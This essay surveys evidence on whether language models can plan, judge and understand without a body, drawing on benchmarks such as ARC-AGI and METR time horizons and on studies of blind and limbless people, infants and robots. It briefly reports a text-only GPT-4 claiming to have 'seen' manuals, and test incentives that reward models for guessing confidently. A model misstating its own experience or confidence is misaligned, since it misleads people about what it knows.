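*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the largest towers required more text than the models could produce. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. When the models could answer with a short program that prints the moves, they were nearly always right. But that program is in many textbooks, and a model can know the method without being able to carry it out. The output limit also can't explain the failure at nine disks, where the whole answer would take about 5,000 tokens.

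Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't get across in a three-person boat under the rules. Apple mistakenly counted the models' answers to these as failures, though the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested Gemini 2.5 Pro on possible crossings, and the model solved some with more than 100 pairs. It still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it only had to produce a few moves at a time.

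Another suggested explanation was that models pick each token partly at random, so a long answer will eventually include a bad pick. When Apple reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, the model began failing on puzzles with one fewer disk.

Apple had found a real limit, but the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can follow a known rule over many steps without a mistake. That limit is now much higher. In experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts.

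### Looking for plans inside the network

A correct plan doesn't show how the model produced it. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it finished a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present before Claude wrote the first word of its line. A model that considered only its next word would not look for a rhyme until it reached the end of the line.

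They then changed those patterns to test whether they affected what Claude wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this didn't rhyme. The early words of the line changed to suit the new ending, so Claude was using the planned word to construct the rest of the line.

Nobody had designed a component for this planning, but it extends only one line ahead. Anthropic said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

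A clearer case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network suggests a move before any search begins. Recent versions of that network are transformers, the design language models use. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could read the network's move two turns ahead from its internal activity 92% of the time in positions where one line of play was clearly best. Disrupting the activity that carried this information made the network choose worse moves. Training had therefore produced some look-ahead in a network that engineers hadn't built to search. As with AlphaGo Zero, though, the program is much stronger when it also runs the search engineers wrote.

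### The ARC-AGI tests

In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver has to work out the rules as well as use them. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each task has its own rule for changing a grid of coloured squares. The solver sees a few grids before and after the change, then has to produce the "after" version of a new grid. In one task, the "before" grids contain green outlines, and the "after" grids have yellow inside every closed outline.

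In March 2026, even the newest language models that answer immediately still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Models that reason in writing first had passed 90% by then, while the average person gets about 64%. This counts against the view that the tasks require a new kind of machine, because developers got the improvement by training the same sort of network to write out its reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task. The average person in ARC Prize's tests scored about 60%. In the 2026 contest, entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the best scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

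ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games without instructions. One of its games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to find out by moving around what the guards do and what counts as winning. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, which led the author of *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* to that conclusion. By December the scores looked like this:

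| Model | With only its own notes | With its reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A typical person would score below 100%. People can solve all the games, but ARC Prize bases its human standard for each level only on players who finished that level.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to the software around the model, but that software adds only memory, with no planner or checker. With this help, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting on "none". With only its own notes, it needed the maximum setting to reach 62.7%. The large difference between the two columns therefore reflects memory more than planning, and it supports the continual-learning view more than the architecture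 view.

Astra's notes are more relevant to planning. It invented a shorthand for each game. In a game about mechanisms that stretch and rotate, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for three moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra had built the main parts of LeCun's design, a world model and a search over it, for one game while playing it.

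The games are small and follow fixed rules, so success at them doesn't show that a model could predict what happens in a kitchen. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas.

### Small recursive networks

Two small networks seemed to support the architecture view in 2025. The Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million weights, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung followed it with the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million. Both are recursive, meaning they repeatedly run the same small network on their own output. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than many language models thousands of times its size.

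But recursion may not be the reason. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and got the same score. All three systems train on the example pairs of the puzzles they are about to solve, without seeing the answers to the puzzles themselves. This training, which is a form of learning after deployment, may provide most of the benefit. ARC Prize had already reached a similar conclusion about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because replacing it with a transformer of the same size lowered the score only slightly.

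The evidence for recursion is stronger on hard Sudoku. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 87% of its test puzzles, while a network that had to give the answer in one pass solved none. Solving a Sudoku takes a long chain of deductions, each depending on the last, so Byrnes's limit on serial steps applies. The results from recursive networks show that a system needs some way to take many steps in sequence, but a language model can also do this by reasoning in writing.

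### How long a task can an AI finish?

Games and Sudoku take minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures whether models can stay on course for longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* amounts to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

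where t is how long a person takes and b sets how quickly success falls off. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually works much faster than a person.

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6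 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one handles the human data, but that plausible errors in the data could more than double or halve a model's horizon. The same proportional increase in horizon also isn't equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5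 hours.

A week of work on one problem requires some sort of planning, but METR's tasks, unlike many jobs, have clear goals that a program can check, so the agent can often test its work and fix it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

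In METR's data, on tasks of around two hours, which was about GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from small random errors accumulating, as in LeCun's compounding-error argument, most tasks of the same length should have had mixed results. It seems more likely that GPT-5 lacked something that particular tasks required.

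### Knowing what you know

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states how confident it is each time. It says 90% on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It says 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and one common measure averages the mismatch:

$$\frac{60}{100}\,|0.90-0.75| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.09$$

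The model got 69 questions right, so it could get a perfect score of 0 by giving 69% as its confidence in every answer. Those ratings would be no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also check discrimination, meaning whether a model gives higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

Pretraining produces calibration even though it isn't an explicit goal. A model lowers its average surprisal by giving each token its true probability, so overconfidence raises surprisal. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after later training. Pretraining therefore gave GPT-4 a kind of self-monitoring, which later training damaged.

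Adam Kalai and colleagues explained in 2025 how training and testing can teach a model to ignore its doubts. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model does best by always guessing. They suggested taking away points for mistakes. If each mistake costs 9 points, a model that is right with probability c gains

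$$c - 9(1-c)$$

on average, which is positive only when c is above 90%.

OpenAI's models show how much behaviour can change. On a test of obscure facts, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. If it had declined at random, it would have got only about half as many right as o4-mini. It got almost as many right, so it must have predicted fairly well which questions it would get wrong and declined to answer many of them.

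Christopher Ackerman tested the same ability in 2025 without asking models for their confidence. In one of his games, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. Models released since early 2024 increasingly kept the questions they could answer, though the ability was coarse and depended on the setting. Differences between similar models suggested that the later stages of training affect it.

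The results are worse on longer tasks. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut reported in December 2025 that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, and several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling which tasks they would fail, although newer Claude models were. The models made roughly sensible choices about which tasks to take on, given their own estimates, so in Nelson and Narens's terms the problem was more with monitoring than control. Some models became more realistic after seeing their own failures in the context window.

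People are overconfident too, particularly on hard questions, so an AI doesn't need perfect calibration to match them. GPT-4 had trouble checking its own answers, but *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that later models improved their plans by criticizing them, without an outside checker.

### Judging a plan before trying it

A planner also has to tell a good plan from a bad one before carrying it out. In LeCun's design, the cost module does this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do it for research. Baig and colleagues collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before final scoring, and the test includes only pairs on which they felt strongly. Claude Fable 5, the best model,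 agreed with them 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. Fable 5's score is therefore at the edge of what guessing could produce, but its distance from the human score is harder to explain by chance. A more basic limit of TASTE is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model would lose points for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgement was better.

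Models are weak here in other tests too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, her employer, and none met its standard for employees. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 1,099 research proposals and warn that agents without this kind of judgement will produce flawed research faster.

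The best current evidence for the architecture view is that models that plan as well as dedicated software and have proved famous conjectures can barely tell which of two experiments is more worth doing. If the same training improved planning and proof but not judgement, perhaps judgement needs a separate component.

But the training wasn't the same. Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics and code because a program can mark each attempt within seconds. Finding out whether a research direction was good can take a year, and people may still disagree afterwards. Human researchers get that feedback over a career and remember it. A supporter of the continual-learning view would say that models lack judgement because they have never had such a career. One way to test this would be to train an ordinary model on thousands of old proposals whose outcomes are known, and see whether it catches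 up with experts on new ones. If it did, judgement wouldn't require a special part.

### What counts as special machinery?

Suppose a general-purpose model plans as well as a person when it has a notebook, a search program and a checker. Supporters of the architecture view could credit the extra parts. Their opponents could reply that the model is still an ordinary language model, and that people also use notebooks.

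Comparing systems with and without purpose-built planning machinery helps show whether planning emerges from training. In July 2026 Jens Lehmann and two colleagues got 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with a system called Tycho, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes as a language model with a helper. The helper builds a model of the game in code, tests it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. On the same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 38.3% on the public games with only better memory added. The gap made purpose-built machinery look very valuable, but five weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different set of games without it. Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* predicts this pattern.

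The contest entries are harder to classify because they use many parts at once. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system built on an open model, which runs on a single graphics card for the games. Its agents test guesses about each game with short series of moves and write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. For the grid puzzles, a separate refiner revises the answers. People designed this routine, which resembles the self-monitoring that supporters of the architecture view call for. But much of it consists of instructions and files for a general model, so it is closer to teaching the model good habits than to adding a new component to it. Frieder credits no single component with the result.

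For comparison, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a solver with no neural network, which searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that the two together beat either alone. This doesn't show that a combination is needed to reach that score, and other entries later scored far higher.

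The programs that Astra wrote for the maze are the most awkward case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models. Astra did better by writing down rules and searching over them than it could have by intuition, which supports the claim that good planning needs explicit models and search. But Astra produced these itself, which counts against the claim that engineers have to build them in.

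Marcus also complains that outsiders don't know how Astra works. OpenAI hasn't published its design, so nobody outside the company can rule out a planning component. DeepSeek-R1 is weaker, but its design and weights are public, and it is a transformer with no planning component. It solved 93 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems in which every name had been replaced by a random string.

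## How much can be learned without a body or a social life?

Astra could write itself a planning program, but it couldn't give itself a body. Researchers can't test how much that matters by raising a person without a body, so they have studied people born without a sense or some limbs, and compared what models know with what people know.

### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that someone blind from birth could learn to say that marigolds are yellow without understanding what yellow is. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. In the main task, people sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. How often blind people put any two animals in the same pile was then correlated with how often sighted people did, giving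 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of white animals, such as polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pile of pink ones, but blind people did not.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has feathers and wings, but you can't infer that a swan is white from knowing that it is a bird. If blind people had relied mainly on sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found much the easiest of the three to put into words. Inferring appearance from the kind of animal has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that both blind and sighted people judged elephants to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged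 bears to be larger than cows.

Knowing how colour works is different from knowing what colour something is. In a 2021 study by the same laboratory, blind people were less likely than sighted people to know that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour and two cars to be different colours, and they made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

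In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how many colours manufactured objects would have. Both groups gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals. One sighted person explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while one blind person reasoned that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted person's at 0.72.

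A text-only version of GPT-4 correlated at about 0.5 with both groups. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, like the two books, and when the researchers looked at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 matched blind people (0.60) better than sighted people (0.23). With only 30 pairs, that could be chance. It would make sense, though, since neither GPT-4 nor the blind participants had ever seen the objects. (GPT-4 nonetheless explained its answer about manuals by describing "most I've seen".)

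Brain scans suggest that sighted people store colour knowledge in two ways. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), by Xiaoying Wang and colleagues, compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early life. In sighted people, fruits and vegetables of similar colours produced similar activity in a part of the visual cortex that responds to colour. Blind people didn't show this pattern there, but both groups showed it in part of the left temporal lobe.

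The two stores also seem to depend on each other. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 33 stroke patients. Patients with more damage to the fibres linking a language area to the visual cortex had weaker colour patterns in the visual cortex and knew less about the colours of objects. So even for people who can see, knowing that bananas are yellow may depend partly on language.

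### Recognising actions without arms

Some neuroscientists have argued that you understand what a guitarist is doing by simulating the same movements in your own motor system. People born without arms can't do this, because they have never made the movements. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. These participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as well as other people did, though there was some variation between individuals.

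Seven years later the same researchers tested more people and revised part of that conclusion. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) showed videos of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar, to eight people with this condition and 27 others. Viewers first saw a third of a second of each video, then longer and longer clips until they could name the action. The people without typical arms needed to see no more of the video than the others did.

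People with missing or shortened arms did worse when the researchers reduced the actor to 12 moving dots. Their median score was 10 out of 20 arm actions recognised, compared with 14 in the comparison group. On 20 actions that didn't depend on the arms, such as walking backwards, the medians were 18 and 17. One participant, born without typical arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both sets of actions. When the researchers showed the same arm actions as ordinary video, almost everyone recognised all of them. Having made a movement yourself seems to help you recognise it when the picture is poor, but you can recognise it without that experience.

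### What this rules out

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, separate three possibilities. When people think about something, reactivating the senses or movements involved might be necessary, might help without being necessary, or might make no difference. They argue that the evidence from blind people rules out the strongest claim, that reactivation is necessary.

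A defender of that claim could reply that blind people use their other senses to understand colour. Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. But Ostarek and Bottini point out that blind people's colour knowledge appears in brain areas associated with language. If it depended on remembered sounds or textures, one would expect to find it in areas for hearing or touch.

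There is better evidence for the weaker claim, that reactivating the senses helps. In one experiment, 205 people judged whether words named living things while also doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things people know mainly by sight. This fits Barsalou's theory that concepts are partly made of perception, as long as concepts can be made of something else when perception isn't available.

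This evidence also can't show that a mind could exist without a body, because every participant had a body and several working senses, and had grown up among other people. Text-only language models are a closer test, since they have never had any of these.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Seven of the features, such as how exciting a thing is, don't directly concern a sense or a movement. Six are about the senses, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it, and five are about using parts of the body.

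People don't fully agree about such things, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as the standard. The table shows the number of features on which a model agreed with individual people about as much as people agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
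| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The embodiment view would predict this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low motor scores. People may not write much about which muscles they use, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation supports the embodiment view.

They also tried to measure the effect of training on images. By their account, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images helped, the newer models should have improved most on features closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, and they did. How closely a feature is related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

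The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because each pair of models differed in many other ways. GPT-4 also came much closer to people on taste. GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures are an unlikely explanation, because people's ratings of how much they taste things are almost unrelated to their ratings of how much they see them. It's also unclear whether GPT-4 had been trained on pictures, since Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts on a task about sensory contrasts. The best score, 72%, came from BERT, a small text-only model from 2018.

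Further training on text can also narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance. The ratings come from people who have bodies, but a model can learn from them without having a body itself.

By 2026 the gap in ratings was small. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on a similar rating task, and the best came within about 0.1 of the human level of correlation. But the models did much worse when they had to come up with four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: those about the senses and movement, those about feelings and other internal states, those about social life, and mere word associations. They then checked whether models and people gave each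 kind of answer to the same words.

No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Bigger models weren't reliably closer to people.

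The people in the original study responded to German words, while the models got English translations, which might explain some of the gap. But a second experiment, based on a different study, gave nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. The models seem to have learned what people associate with bodies and feelings, but don't produce those associations as people do. This difference in process could also affect results, for instance if a model advising someone about a funeral produced synonyms for grief first, but this experiment didn't test for such effects.

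### Words from a child's camera

Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested what a network could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a baby had worn on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with a transcript of what people said. The recordings covered a small fraction of the time he was awake.

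Their network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and each sentence into another list of the same length. Training made the lists similar when the frame and the sentence came from the same moment, and different when they didn't. If $v_i$ is the list for frame i and $u_j$ the list for sentence j, half of what training minimised was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

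where N is the number of pairs in a batch and τ controls how sharply the network must separate right matches from wrong ones. The other half does the same starting from the sentences. A single kitchen scene with the word "ball" in it teaches the network very little. Over many scenes, though, the one thing that keeps turning up with "ball" is a ball.

The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames and having it pick the frame that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, got 66.7%. The network did only modestly well at recognising 64 other kinds of object in pictures that didn't come from the child's recordings.

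Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with three children, using automatic transcripts and 41 words. The best network for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The researchers suspect that the third child's network did worst because the parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Using about three and a half times as much data from the first child raised a network's score on the original test from 56.9% to 63.2%, a surprisingly small gain.

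So a network can start learning what words refer to without moving, touching anything or talking to anyone. But the child who wore the camera did all of these. He turned his head towards what interested him, and adults talked to him about what he was looking at. His movements and his family's speech therefore determined the data the network learned from, as the results for the third child suggest. Matching pictures to common nouns, which the network learned to do, is also only a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language.

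### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot can try things out for itself. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested a general robot model called π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data. A two-armed robot on wheels put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and tidied a bedroom. It often made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in carrying it out. In November the company reported that a successor, which had learned partly from its own attempts, could fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Robots have almost certainly improved since, but Ryu's comments about dexterity suggest that their hands were still a problem in 2026.

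Robot data is much scarcer than text. π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. A person who is awake for 15 hours a day gets that much experience in under four weeks. But π0.5 also learned from other robots and from pictures and text on the web. When trained without the web data, it was worse at following instructions about kinds of objects that weren't in the robot data. So a robot can benefit from what a model learns without a body.

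Generalist AI, another robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. Compared with the waking hours of a childhood, that is

$$\frac{270{,}000}{15 \times 365 \times 18} \approx 2.7$$

or nearly three childhoods. If robots still handle objects much worse than an 18-year-old after that much data, the number of hours isn't the whole problem. The hours may be less useful than a child's, because a child chooses what to try next and feels the result.

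LeCun's approach is to have AI learn most of what a robot needs from video. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The group then trained it on only 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To plan, the model searches for the movement whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal.

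In two laboratories that weren't in its training data, this method picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. It took 16 seconds to plan each movement, against four minutes for a rival world model that predicts every pixel. The researchers had to give it pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup. Training on video evidently teaches a model a lot about how things move and reduces the amount of robot data needed for simple tasks, but it hasn't yet produced anything like a person's skill with objects.

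Rodney Brooks thinks humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people, because video leaves out touch. In a September 2025 essay, he wrote that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, and that nobody has a good way to record what they sense. He described an experiment in which a woman picked up a match and lit it, then tried again after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips. She could still see the match and move her fingers normally, but she fumbled and took about four times as long.

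People who control robots remotely provide some evidence against Brooks. Using only cameras and simple grippers, they can thread a zip tie or fold a shirt without feeling either, so touch may matter less for ordinary chores than for fine work like lighting a match. But even if Brooks is right about every task, he has shown only that skilled handling requires touch. The ratings and the evidence from people born without arms are more informative about whether a model that has never touched anything has a poorer understanding of matches.

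### A person or a screen

Babies can learn more from a person than from a recording. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues at the University of Washington had a Mandarin speaker read to and play with nine-month-old American babies in 12 sessions of 25 minutes each. Afterwards the babies could tell apart two similar Mandarin consonants about as well as babies in Taiwan could, and better than babies who had similar sessions in English. Other babies got the Mandarin sessions as video or sound alone, and showed no sign of learning.

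The speaker may not have needed to be physically present. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to two-year-olds, who learned from someone in the room and from someone on a video call, but not from a recording of a video call with another child. The recorded speaker's pauses and replies didn't fit what the child watching was doing. In 2018, Kuhl's group let babies start videos of Mandarin speakers by touching a screen. The babies' brain activity showed signs of learning if they did this with another baby, but not if they did it alone.

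These results support the social half of the embodiment view more than the physical half, because a person on a screen can respond to a child but can't hand her a toy. A chatbot can also respond, although its weights don't change during the conversation the way a baby's brain does.

Responsive people may also help babies mainly by keeping their attention, which is help a neural network doesn't need. In 2021 Thomas Schatz and colleagues trained a model only on recordings of English or Japanese speech. The version trained on Japanese was worse at telling "r" from "l", as are babies growing up with Japanese. Speech sounds can therefore be learned without social contact, even if a nine-month-old doesn't usually learn them that way.

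### Growing up without an accessible language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't sign when the child is born. Such children have a body, a family and people to play with, but may have little language they can perceive. Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children for a 2007 study of how children come to understand other people's beliefs. In a typical test, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. Deaf children with deaf, signing parents did as well as hearing children, while deaf children with hearing parents were behind, even on versions of the tests that needed little language.

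Deafness can't explain the delay, because the children of signing parents were deaf too. A 2009 study by Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas suggests that the delay can last into adulthood. They tested users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Adults who had learned an early form of the language, with few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse on a false-belief test than younger people who had learned a richer form. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

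Number is an even clearer case. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated through gestures of their own. They had jobs and handled money, but when asked to match a group of more than three objects, they often got the number slightly wrong.

This evidence counts against the view that a body and company are enough, since these people had both and still lacked something that language normally provides. Language models have plenty of language but no childhood, so they might be expected to do well on these tests, and they mostly do. In a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse than people at recognising when someone had said something tactless by accident, apparently because it tended not to commit to an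 answer.

Models' understanding was less reliable than those scores suggest. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. In a 2024 test, models usually answered correctly when asked whether a shopper knew that the crisps in a sealed can were mouldy, but were much worse at predicting that she would buy them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did better than models that don't, so some of the weakness came from answering immediately.

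### Inventing uses for things

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that language models are good at passing on what people already know, while children find out new things by acting on the world. In 2023, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested part of this with a simple problem in which you have to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. People associate the ruler most closely with a compass, but only the teapot works.

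Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults about 95%. GPT-4 chose it about 76% of the time, and the other models did worse. When asked only which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Gopnik and her colleagues concluded that models are better at reproducing associations than at inventing.

But 76% is quite a high score for a system that has never held a teapot, since guessing would give 33%. Small children scored only about nine points higher than GPT-4, a gap that later models could easily close. Choosing the teapot from a list is also much easier than thinking of it unaided. On MacGyver, a larger set of household problems from 2023, Yufei Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 often proposed physically impossible steps, though it made fewer such mistakes when it reviewed its own answers.

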